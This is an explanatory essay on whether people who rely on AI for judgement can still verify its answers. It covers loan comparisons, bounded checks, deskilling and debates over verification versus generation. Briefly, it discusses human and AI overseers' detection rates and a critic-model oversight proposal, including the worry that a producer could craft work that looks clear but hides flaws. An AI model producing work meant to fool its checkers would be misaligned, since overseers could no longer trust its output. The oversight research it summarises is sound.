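# Outsourcing judgement to AI: whether people who never learned to reason for themselves can check its answers

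## What it means to check an AI's answer

Outsourcing judgement to AI means letting an AI system decide what is true or what is best, rather than just having it do a sum or look up a fact such as the population of Leeds. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two job offers to take, and then takes that one, has outsourced a judgement. As this becomes routine, people disagree about whether users can still tell good answers from bad ones. Some hold that telling them apart requires reasoning ability built up through experience, which early reliance on AI may keep people from ever developing. Others reply that people can instead learn to supervise an AI by setting its task, questioning its work and arranging checks on it, without doing the work themselves. A third view is that trust has always rested on track records and institutions rather than individual checking, and that trust in AI can do the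 same.

### Two loans

Suppose someone wants to borrow £10,000 and has two offers, one at 6% a year over three years and one at 5% a year over five. They ask an AI which loan costs less in total. The AI picks the 5% loan because its rate is lower.

That is wrong. The three-year loan takes 36 monthly payments of £304.22, or about £10,952. The five-year loan takes 60 payments of £188.71, or about £11,323. The five-year loan costs £371 more because the borrower pays interest for two more years, even though the rate is lower. The mistake is easy to accept because the five-year loan has both the lower rate and the lower monthly payment.

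The user could have four different grounds for accepting or rejecting the AI's answer.

They could work it out. The monthly payment on a loan of $P$ at a monthly rate $r$ over $n$ months is

$$M = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

and putting in both loans gives the two payments above. A user who can do this didn't need the AI.

They could test the result. If the lenders' quotes state the monthly payments, the user multiplies each by its number of months and compares. This takes a minute and no knowledge of the formula. (The payments do have to come from the lenders. If the AI invented those as well, the user would be multiplying made-up numbers.)

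A user could check the source of an AI's answer. If the AI cites a page comparing loans, the user can open the page, see whether it supports the claim, and ask whether its publisher is in a position to know.

People could also rely on the AI's track record. If it got 98 of its last 100 loan comparisons right, the next one is probably right too. But the record only measures how often the AI gets this kind of answer right, so it can't establish whether a particular answer is right. Someone also had to check those 100 comparisons by some other means to produce the record.

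Checking an AI's answer, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is finding out whether it is right by some means other than the AI's say-so. The user can work the answer out or test it, and either way learns something about the problem itself. Accepting the answer because of its source or that source's track record is deference. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't count as checking by itself. Asking for the working might, if the user then tests a step of it.

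### Bounded and open-ended checks

Multiplying payments by months is a bounded check, a quick test that confirms an answer without redoing the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives several more. To confirm that a vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $A$ (a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks), a student multiplies the two and checks whether $Av = \lambda v$ for the claimed number $\lambda$. Finding the eigenvector takes much more work. Other tests in the paper are weaker. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so an answer of 1.3 is wrong, but an answer of 0.7 passes and may still be wrong. In the loan case, checking that the total is more than £10,000 is a test of this weaker kind, and both loans pass it.

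Making an open-ended check takes nearly as much competence as doing the work. Osano, who calls such checks unbounded, gives the example of deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes some process of growth. An exponential curve keeps accelerating, while a logistic curve levels off. No equation can determine which one fits the case, so somebody has to know about the thing that is growing. The next section covers why this takes so much competence.

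"Should I borrow at all?" is a question of this kind. The answer depends on what the money is for, how secure the borrower's income is, and what they would give up to repay it. Waiting doesn't settle it either, because after five years the borrower knows how things went with the loan but not how they would have gone without it.

The two kinds of question can be very similar. The user asked which loan costs less in total, and that question has a bounded check. If they had asked which loan is better, the £371 would be only part of the answer, because a borrower who can't afford £304 a month may sensibly pay extra for the longer loan.

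A bounded check is also easy only for someone who thinks to run it. The multiplication is primary-school arithmetic, but a user who believes that a lower rate always means a cheaper loan has no reason to do it, because they don't realise that the length of a loan also affects its cost. Much of the disagreement in later sections is about where ideas like that come from, and whether people can pick them up without having worked through such problems themselves.

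### Scoring a checker

To say how well someone checks, it isn't enough to count the errors they catch. Suppose a reader goes through 100 AI answers, of which 10 are wrong, and flags the ones that look wrong:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Right answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reader flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Checking lowered the share of wrong answers from 10% of the original 100 to just under 5% of the 85 that the reader accepted.

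A reader who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% and is no use to anyone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on designing tests of how well people work with AI, makes the point that a test scoring only hits rewards suspicion. Its remedy is to place true but surprising statements among the errors and count false alarms too. The paper then combines the two rates with a formula from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

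$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

$H$ is the hit rate, $FA$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The result, $d'$, measures how well the reader separates wrong answers from right ones. It is about 1.5 for the reader above. Someone who flags answers by tossing a coin has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their $d'$ is zero.

A second quantity, the criterion, measures how readily a person flags answers as wrong, and it can change while $d'$ stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models acting as overseers, explains its measures using the example of a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. An overseer with those rates would reject more than half of the correct answers, yet its $d'$ would be about 2.1, higher than the human reader's. It would be good at telling right answers from wrong ones but far too quick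 to reject them, unless a missed error did so much more harm than a false alarm that the extra rejections were worthwhile. With the loans, a false alarm takes a few minutes of arithmetic and a miss costs £371, so it is sensible for a user to be fairly suspicious.

*Beyond Accuracy* also records "right-reason hits", in which an overseer rejects a wrong answer and names the actual fault. A user who rejects an AI's wrong loan advice on the grounds that "computers can't do money" scores a hit but not a right-reason hit, because the user hasn't found the error.

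Comparing hit and false alarm rates across studies requires checking how each study defines them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Under this definition, a person can have a high hit rate without ever catching an error.

### Over-reliance, deskilling and never-skilling

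Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In the table, the four wrong answers that got through are the cases of over-reliance. Some researchers use the word more widely. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, applies it to delegating too much to AI at the expense of one's own capabilities, which could cover a person who has never accepted a wrong answer. The narrower sense is useful because an experimenter can count the cases. *Brainrot* also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and the two do not always match. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with the help of AI tools, Stein describes an office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable, sees a notice that the tool can make mistakes, skims the answer and sends an email based on it anyway.

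Reliance is distinct from its effects on a person's abilities over time, which can include deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice. A bookkeeper is deskilled if she once compared loans by hand but no longer can after ten years of asking an AI. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it. A student is never-skilled if he has asked an AI from the start and never learned that the length of a loan matters.

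*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the easier harm to spot, because people who used to pass an assessment start doing worse on it. It also describes deskilling as the easiest to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. People who never learned the skill have no earlier score for comparison, so their work may look fine unless somebody tests them without the AI.

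*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing these two risks together with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning a skill wrongly from incorrect AI output. The borrower who comes away from the loan question believing that the lowest rate is always cheapest would be a small example. The same paper notes that expertise is uneven, so a doctor with decades of practice can meet a presentation for which they have no mental template and be closer to a beginner in that case. The risks therefore don't divide strictly by age, though *AI In Dental Education* roughly places never-skilling in the training years and deskilling among experienced clinicians.

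*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) acknowledges that calculators have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic, but considers this tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. It considers language models more worrying because the abilities at risk (critical reasoning, writing, judgement) are broad and connected, and because the models were not yet reliable across them. That last premise dates from September 2025 and is the most likely to have changed.

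### How capable AI is in late 2026

The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. An AI with a ten-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a job that would take an expert ten hours, though the AI may finish much sooner. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Their assessment covered models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

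The hours in an AI's time horizon are an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI also fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its horizon, so somebody has to check which of its answers are wrong.

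METR's evaluators often could not find experts able to beat the best AI models at well-defined programming and optimisation tasks, according to Antipov's *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (2026), a Russian-language account of METR's report. The models' lead shrank quickly on tasks that called for choosing a research direction, assessing someone else's work, or making a decision that could not be quickly verified. The best models graded critiques of philosophical arguments better than experts were estimated to do in five minutes, but no public model matched experts given fifteen. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful enough to include. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models have gone from "clearly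 below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on test design within a year.

Antipov traces much of the gap to training. A model learning to program gets a clear signal of success because code either runs or doesn't, but a model learning to pick promising hypotheses mostly gets no such signal. If the pattern carries over to everyday questions (METR's tasks concern AI research, so this is a guess), AI will be most dependable where users could have run a bounded check, and least dependable where they have no easy check to run. A current model would very probably get the two loans right, but it may be less dependable on whether to borrow at all.

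As errors become rarer, a larger share of the reader's flags are also false alarms. Suppose the AI improves until only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, while the reader from the table still flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Over 1,000 answers, the reader now flags 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. About one flag in seventeen is correct, down from two in five. Most people would give up checking. Stein argues that with automation generally, people check less as it becomes more reliable, so they miss the remaining errors.

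Stein goes further and says that better reliability can make the effect worse. People can catch a smaller share of errors when the AI improves, but still accept fewer wrong answers. The reader who checked the weaker AI let through 40 wrong answers per 1,000, while a reader who never checks the better one lets through 10. Total harm would rise only if people asked the AI more questions, or more important ones, as their confidence grew. Stein thinks they do, since AI makes it easier to attempt complex tasks in fields where the user has no independent standard to judge by. A borrower who has seen the AI get a hundred loan comparisons right may well ask it whether to borrow, though those comparisons are weak evidence that its answer will be right.

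## The case that checking requires reasoning learned first

Philosophers have argued since antiquity that only someone who knows a subject can check an answer in it. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks what use this knowledge would be to a man who knew nothing else.

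Suppose such a man wants to find out whether someone who claims to be a doctor really is one. Medicine deals with health and disease, so he has to judge whether what the person says about them is true and whether the treatment is right. Critias agrees that nobody could do that without knowing medicine. The man may be able to tell that a real doctor has knowledge of some kind, but only another doctor can tell the real one from an impostor. Socrates does suggest a smaller benefit: someone who understands knowledge in general may learn a subject more easily and then examine other people in it more surely.

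One side of the dispute about AI makes the same argument, with "critical thinking" in place of Critias's science and a chatbot in place of the doctor. Socrates goes too far, though. A patient whose dislocated shoulder moves freely again has learned something about the treatment without knowing any medicine, because trying the shoulder is a bounded check. A patient who gets over a cold after taking a remedy has learned much less, because colds go away anyway, and the patient needs a little medical knowledge to realise that.

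### Four premises and their opponents

Applied to AI, the objection has four premises:

1. To rely on an AI's answers well, people have to tell good answers from bad ones.
2. To tell good answers from bad ones, they have to know the subject.
3. People come to know a subject by doing its work.
4. Outsourcing judgement to AI takes that work away.

If all four are true, people who outsource their judgement from the start never gain the knowledge they would need to outsource it well. People who learned the subject first avoid this problem for as long as they remember what they learned.

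Those who think trust can rest on track records deny premise 1. An airline passenger can rely on the pilot without being able to judge the flying. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) answer a version of this point about science in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They say that depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody still understands the matter and other people can question that person, whereas an AI's result may be one that nobody understands. But this only requires that somebody, not every user, can tell good answers from bad.

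Premise 2 is the main target of those who think people can learn to supervise AI. The education writer Stephen Downes answers the claim that critical thinking is specific to a subject with a flat "No it's not." Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think people can learn to judge work they couldn't have produced. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon with AI tools. She couldn't have composed it, but she learned to notice when the lyrics failed to express what she wanted. (She was also the only authority on what she wanted. A borrower is not the authority on which of two loans costs less.)

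Premise 3 is false if people can learn a subject from good explanations without doing much of its work themselves. Premise 4 is false if an AI can make learners do the work, for instance by holding back the answer. Rousse and Scapini largely accept premise 4, conceding that AI may remove the junior jobs and apprenticeships in which people have developed the judgement needed to direct an AI.

### Why knowledge is hard to buy

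If premise 2 is true, people can't easily make up for their ignorance by hiring someone who knows. In *What Money Cannot Buy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth illustrates this with two people who faced smallpox in 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, knew that people who had caught cowpox from their cows didn't get smallpox. He scratched pus from an infected cow into the arms of his wife and two children, and none of them ever caught smallpox. Louis XV of France, who had some of the most respected doctors in Europe, died of it that May.

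Wentworth argues that the king could have offered a fortune for protection and still not have got it, because he couldn't tell Jesty from the quacks who would have turned up for the reward. His own doctors would probably have warned him off Jesty. Wentworth makes the same argument about power in a companion essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Some orders from a president would probably raise GDP, but the president can't identify the people who know which ones.

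The king's one option was to pay for a trial in which some people were given cowpox and others weren't, all of them were near smallpox patients, and somebody counted who fell ill. Reading the result takes no medical knowledge, but somebody has to think of the trial, design it, and pick cowpox from all the remedies on offer. The president doesn't have even this option, because nobody can run the same economy twice with different orders.

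Hiring a teacher instead of an expert doesn't help much either. Wentworth points out that where people sell snake oil, other people will offer to teach the recipe, so the learner has to judge the teacher. A novice who asks an AI to explain loans and then uses the explanation to check the AI's advice has the same problem. If the explanation leaves out the length of the loan, the novice's check will leave it out too.

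Wentworth does think non-experts can improve their odds. They can read a few competing views, since telling which of several supposed experts is right is often easier than working out the answer from nothing. They can also look at incentives, such as Jesty's strong reason to be careful when treating his own family. Wentworth calls such signs "leaky filters at best", and incentives are even less useful for judging a chatbot's answers because an AI has no comparable personal stake. His full solution is to practise the skill oneself.

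In the comments, a reader objects that checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Most complexity theorists believe this is true of many problems that computers solve, and a finished sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. Another commenter agrees, and says that the goals suited to outsourcing are those whose completion is easy to verify. The difficulty is with goals whose completion is hard to verify.

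### Osano's two rules

Osano's paper on university mathematics applies that difference to AI. Where a bounded check exists, students can safely let the AI do the work and check it themselves, even if they could never have produced the answer. An open-ended check can take more skill than the work itself, because noticing a believable mistake in someone else's answer is harder than avoiding one. Osano thinks AI is most useful for the tasks that have no bounded check, such as choosing a model for a messy situation or making a research-level argument. Students learn to do open-ended checks largely by doing the work, so if they hand it to an AI, they may lose the ability to check it.

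Osano calls this the verification instability and compares it to the "ironies of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. Automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator to watch for failures and removes the practice that kept the operator good at spotting them.

The claim about where AI is most useful needs qualifying, because current models are most dependable where success is easy to test, and a lot of their value lies there. Osano's claim that AI is most tempting where checks are open-ended is stronger, since people who can't judge a business plan are often the ones who most want somebody to judge it for them.

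Two rules follow from the argument. The first, "construct before you delegate", means that students should build up the knowledge they need to understand and verify a class of work before they routinely hand it to AI. Osano expects this to take a lot of unaided practice, but doesn't insist that students master every step by hand. The second rule is that students should delegate only what they can check. That limit depends on the task as well as on the student. Someone who can multiply payments by months may safely ask an AI which loan costs less, but that skill doesn't qualify them to delegate the question of whether to borrow.

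Osano illustrates the rules with two problems. One is to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the vector $(1, 1)$ by a factor of 3 and leaves $(1, -1)$ as it is, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Suppose an AI gets both eigenvalues right but pairs 3 with $(1, -1)$. The student multiplies:

$$A\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2-1 \\ 1-2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

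If the AI were right, the result would be $(3, -3)$. So the pairing is wrong.

A student who couldn't have found the eigenvectors can still run this check, because it takes only a few multiplications and knowing what an eigenvector is. Osano says otherwise, but that contradicts Osano's own account of bounded checks, which is the better guide. The student does have to use the right check, though. Osano also mentions that the eigenvalues should add up to the sum of the diagonal entries ($2 + 2 = 4$) and multiply to the determinant ($2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$). The AI's wrong answer passes both tests, because they only concern the eigenvalues and the mistake is in which eigenvector goes with which eigenvalue. A student who had memorised those two tests without understanding them would accept it.

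The other problem is to decide how many fish people can take from a lake each year without destroying the stock. A simple model is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP\left(1 - \frac{P}{K}\right) - H$$

where $P$ is the size of the stock, $r$ its growth rate when it is small, $K$ the largest stock the lake can support, and $H$ the yearly catch. The stock grows fastest when it is at half of $K$, and it then adds $rK/4$ a year. An AI that somebody asks for the largest sustainable catch will typically answer $rK/4$. The arithmetic is correct, and no substitution will show anything wrong with it.

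If $r = 0.4$ and $K = 1{,}000$ tonnes, the AI's answer is 100 tonnes a year. But if the true growth rate is 0.36, the stock never adds more than 90 tonnes a year, and a catch of 100 eventually wipes it out. Starting from 500 tonnes, the stock falls by only about 10 tonnes in the first year, which would be easy to miss in a survey, and it is gone after about 21 years. With a catch of 80 tonnes, the stock would have survived the same mistake and settled at about 667 tonnes. Even if the estimates are right, a catch of 100 leaves no margin for a bad year. Osano therefore thinks a defensible answer is a range below the maximum, with the assumptions stated. A student should also ask whether this kind of growth curve suits the fish.

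Osano claims that only a student who has done the underlying analysis can see what is wrong with the single figure, which seems too strong. A fisheries manager who has never solved a differential equation may know that surveys are often off by 10%, and may ask what happens to the stock if this one is. The manager has the knowledge that premise 2 requires, but gained it through different work from the AI's. So the example is good evidence that checking requires knowledge of the subject, but weaker evidence that the checker must have done the same mathematics by hand.

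### Why psychologists tie thinking to subject knowledge

Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, doubts that a general skill of critical thinking can stand in for knowledge of each subject. In American Educator's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* (2020), he grants that some principles hold in every field, such as that large samples are more reliable than small ones. But people who have learned a principle in one setting often don't notice that it applies in another. For example, they see that two throws won't show whether dice are loaded, but decide from two bad test results that a pupil is bad at maths.

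He describes an experiment in which researchers asked people how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also damages the healthy tissue around it. Some had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, a problem with the same structure and solution, but they still couldn't solve the medical problem. Nearly everyone solved it when the researchers mentioned that the story might help, so they were able to use the idea but hadn't thought to.

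The borrower with the two loans is in much the same position. Most people comparing a phone contract at £20 a month for a year with one at £15 a month for two years would see that the second costs more in total. When comparing two loans, the same people may look only at the interest rates, because lenders advertise those, and never think about how long each loan lasts.

The tumour experiment also gives some support to the opposing view. A single hint had a huge effect, so a checklist with the line "how long is each loan?" might be all the borrower needs. Someone who knows about loans has to write that line, but it needn't be the borrower.

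Willingham's other reason is that people often need facts before they can apply a principle. Students can learn that a control group should match the experimental group in everything except the treatment. But no two groups match in everything, so the experimenter has to know which differences matter. In an experiment on learning, that means knowing the research on learning. Even experts lose much of their advantage outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, are not good at diagnosing heart patients.

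Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist at the Open University of the Netherlands, holds the same view, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a feature in *Nature*. He says critical thinking has no single form that suits every subject. *You Cannot Offload Understanding* cites Chase and Simon's classic 1973 study of chess. Chess masters who glanced at a position from a game could rebuild it far better than novices, but they had no advantage when the pieces stood at random, because what they had learned was how chess positions look, which helps only with chess.

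People may still be able to learn to think critically. Willingham says teachers can teach specific skills, and describes students who learned to evaluate evidence in psychology and then did better on a test of that skill. He also says researchers aren't sure whether general thinking skills exist. Downes replies that people who have learned critical thinking are less likely to fall for disinformation. Disinformation is a favourable example for Downes, because asking who published a claim, and why, exposes a lot of it whatever the subject. Those questions wouldn't reveal the problem with the AI's recommendation of the 5% loan, which was a mistake about loans with no hidden motive behind it.

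Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Chalkbeat that knowledge matters, but that AI makes it essential for children to learn to think and solve problems (*In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically*, 2026). She said schools might have to drop some facts from social studies to make room. If Willingham is right in his column for the union's magazine, pupils would then lose some of the material they need to think with.

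### Misjudging what one knows

Osano's ceiling works only if people know which answers they can verify, and there is evidence that they often don't. Osano cites research in which students' confidence in their understanding of technical material was only weakly related to how well they had understood it. Zhang reports a 2021 study in which people who had used Google mistook what they found for their own knowledge and overestimated how well they would do without Google. Zhang also reports a survey of young people in the Philippines in which 63% were confident that they could recognise fake news, but only 26% could.

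People who know little about a subject have trouble seeing what they are missing. A borrower who has never heard that a loan's term matters doesn't notice that he has ignored it, because he knows what an interest rate is, he has compared two of them, and the AI's answer matches his.

In *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, Ravindran reports that when he added oral exams to his take-home assignments, many students who had handed in excellent work couldn't answer basic questions about their methods. They seemed surprised that he wanted to ask. One teacher's impression is weak evidence, since students could hand in work they didn't understand before AI as well. But their surprise suggests they didn't realize how little they understood, because a student who knows he is bluffing expects questions.

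Ravindran sorts uses of AI by how much the user knows and whether anyone can check the output against facts. His "danger zone" is a novice using AI for a matter of judgement, such as a junior analyst assessing an unfamiliar industry. This is close to Osano's position, but Ravindran also worries about novices when the output can be checked. For example, a student who can confirm the answers to a set of physics problems may still not understand the physics.

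### The calculator comparison

The best-known reply is that people once had the same fear about calculators. Osano accepts that the feared collapse didn't happen. Mental arithmetic got worse, but schools shifted their attention to number sense, and students went on learning mathematics. Osano's explanation is that students learned the basics first and the calculator then took over only a narrow part of the work. It did that part reliably and gave no answers for the rest, so students still had to learn how to set up a model or write a proof. AI offers plausible output for every part of the work, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

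The argument is right that AI has a wider scope than a calculator. A calculator can't answer "should I borrow?", so nobody ever outsourced that question to one. An AI will answer it, and will also attempt any task in a mathematics degree.

The part about reliability is weaker. Ravindran goes further than Osano and says that a calculator's errors are likely to be obvious. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this in *When calculators lie* by programming an on-screen calculator to add 15% to some of its answers, and they say the result demonstrates "uncritical calculator usage among college students". A real calculator can give equally wrong answers when someone presses a wrong key or picks the wrong formula, and it displays them just as it displays correct ones. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* covers three studies of calculators. In one, students with calculators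 made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, and another found no significant difference. A calculator gives a precise answer even when the user enters the wrong sum, so its output can mislead people about more than arithmetic.

AI has also improved since the 2023 source that Osano relies on for the claim that AI is confidently wrong without marking the limits of its competence. A current model will very rarely get the eigenvectors of a two-by-two matrix wrong, so it is now about as safe as a calculator for that sort of problem. The contrast with calculators is now strongest for open-ended questions such as the catch from the lake, where an AI can do all its sums correctly and still give bad advice.

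It is also hard to know why calculators did so little harm. Osano's explanation is that pupils learned arithmetic by hand first. But schools kept teaching hand arithmetic, so there was no large group of pupils who never learned it to compare them with. The history fits equally well with the idea that hand arithmetic was never very important for later mathematics. So the comparison with calculators gives some reassurance about bounded tasks and very little about other tasks. Osano similarly concludes that it can't settle whether delegating to AI is safe, and doesn't claim that it proves the pessimists right.

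### Whether the work has to come first

Osano names premise 3 as the most important uncertainty in the argument. Mathematicians have mostly learned by working problems by hand, but this may only reflect how universities have taught. If AI can bring students to a solid understanding with much less of that work, the rule about constructing first will need revision. Osano calls the rule's present strictness "a bet on a still-open question" and says nobody has yet tested the proposed teaching sequence on students.

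Researchers who study learning also disagree about what kind of work is needed. John Sweller's cognitive load theory holds that beginners learn best from worked examples, because searching for a solution unaided uses up the attention they need for learning. In Manu Kapur's experiments, by contrast, groups that struggled with a problem and failed before receiving instruction learned more than groups that had good support from the start. Osano points out that neither camp would give a beginner a finished solution to copy. Students benefit from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems on their own, and from failure when they did the struggling themselves.

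That suggests a weaker version of premise 3, in which people come to know a subject by thinking hard about its problems, whether or not they solve them unaided. This version is more plausible, but it makes premise 4 depend on how people use AI. An AI that supplies finished answers removes the thinking, but Osano notes that the same AI could withhold the answer and ask the student to attempt the problem. Osano adds that in one school experiment, a tutor restricted to hints didn't show the harm that an unrestricted one did. In *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*, An, Baumer and colleagues, who teach at liberal arts colleges, similarly think AI holds students back when it provides answers instead of helping them refine their understanding.

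A direct test would give two groups of beginners the same number of hours of practice. One group would solve problems by hand, and the other would predict, explain and criticise an AI's solutions. Both would then look for mistakes in open-ended work like the fishing problem, without AI help. If the second group did as well as the first, students wouldn't have to construct before they delegate, at least not in the way Osano means.

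The loan case shows that a little practice in working out an answer oneself might sometimes be enough. A borrower who asks which loan is cheaper and accepts the answer learns nothing about loans, but one who guesses first, then looks at the lenders' totals and asks why the guess was wrong, could find out in a few minutes that a loan's term affects its total cost, without seeing the formula for a monthly payment. This method doesn't help with deciding whether to borrow at all, because there is no total to compare the guess with.

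## The case that people can learn to supervise and question AI

People who think users can learn to supervise AI mostly reject the second premise, that only someone who knows a subject can tell good answers from bad ones. They argue, in part, that checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it.

### Answers that are easy to check

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on needs 23 divisions to find one, while someone who is told they are 83 and 97 can check with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes of 1,000 digits each, where confirming the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible. Cook thinks the unreliability of generative AI matters much less for problems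 like this.

Computer-checked proofs apply the same idea to mathematics. An ordinary proof leaves out the steps its author thinks obvious, so a reader has to know enough to fill them in. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who couldn't prove the theorem can run that program and rely on the result, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists formalised proofs as easy to verify and human-written proofs as hard to verify. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, groups Lean with running code to see whether it works.

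The reader still has to understand the statement that Lean has checked. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when 3 and 5 are treated as natural numbers, because natural numbers don't include negatives. Someone who doesn't know this may misread a statement that involves subtraction and rely on a theorem that is true but isn't the one they wanted. Understanding a statement takes some mathematics, though usually far less than proving it.

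People can also make a check easier by preparing it in advance. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a competition problem, which anybody can mark with the answer key. Similarly, a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. Only the person who writes the key or the tests has to know the subject. The one-line checklist for borrowers would work the same way.

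Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### The dispute over checking and producing

Wentworth, who also argued that knowledge is hard to buy, thinks people generalise too far from examples like factoring, where an answer is easier to check than to find. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition to computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But that supports only what Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim", that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

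His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but there is no general method for checking whether a program halts.

Several commenters thought this proved less than it seemed to. One pointed out that the person who asks for the work can choose what to accept, so if it isn't obvious whether a program halts, they can ask for another. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Nobody could easily confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, so the customer asks for a taller one. Another commenter said that verifying means checking a proof that the producer supplies, and that the customer can send back any proof that is too hard to follow.

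A supplied proof can make an answer much easier to check. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but someone who sees only a very large number has to factor it to find out whether it is the product of two primes. If the factors are supplied too, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick test that both are prime. A supervisor who can't judge an answer on its own can therefore ask for a way to test it.

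Wentworth replied that sending work back helps less against someone trying to fool the checker, because they will look for work that seems clear but isn't. He also thought that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The first commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that delegating to AI only requires a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

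They also disagreed about how far criticism from an AI can help. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but once somebody points it out, confirming that it is real is usually easy. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on this difference in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he proposes having a second language model point out possible bugs to the human reviewer. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice when this fails. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for writing harmful code that looks innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Another participant noted that confirming each reported bug doesn't establish that there are no others.

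For ordinary users, the replies mostly succeed, because a borrower needs only a way to get answers they can test, not a method that works on every possible answer. But people send work back only if they notice that something is unclear. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), distinguishes work that leaves a reviewer unsure, which they can reject, from work that the reviewer confidently misjudges. The commenter expects the second, more dangerous case to be rare with a good reviewer. It is probably much more common with novices, such as the borrower who accepted the 5% loan without any doubts.

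Wentworth thinks such misjudgements are the norm. He expects that research into almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal flaws he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble, since they don't know what to pay attention to. A layperson can see whether the photos load on a website like Instagram, but not whether it stores passwords safely. Wei uses such a site as an example of something any layperson can quickly verify works properly, but it fits Wentworth's worry better than Wei's point.

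A commenter replied that buyers have limited time and don't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that improves their lives. The commenter added that people benefit hugely from deferring to others instead of reinventing everything. This seems right for refrigerators. Even one with hidden flaws is much better than one its owner would have built, so the owner was right to delegate the work despite being a poor judge of it. The argument is weaker where a hidden flaw could do serious damage, as with the stored passwords.

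### Judging work one can't do

People also often direct others more skilled than themselves. An editor can see that a chapter drags without being able to write the novel. A patient with a bad knee can tell the surgeon that walking matters more than running, ask what would happen without surgery, and get a second opinion.

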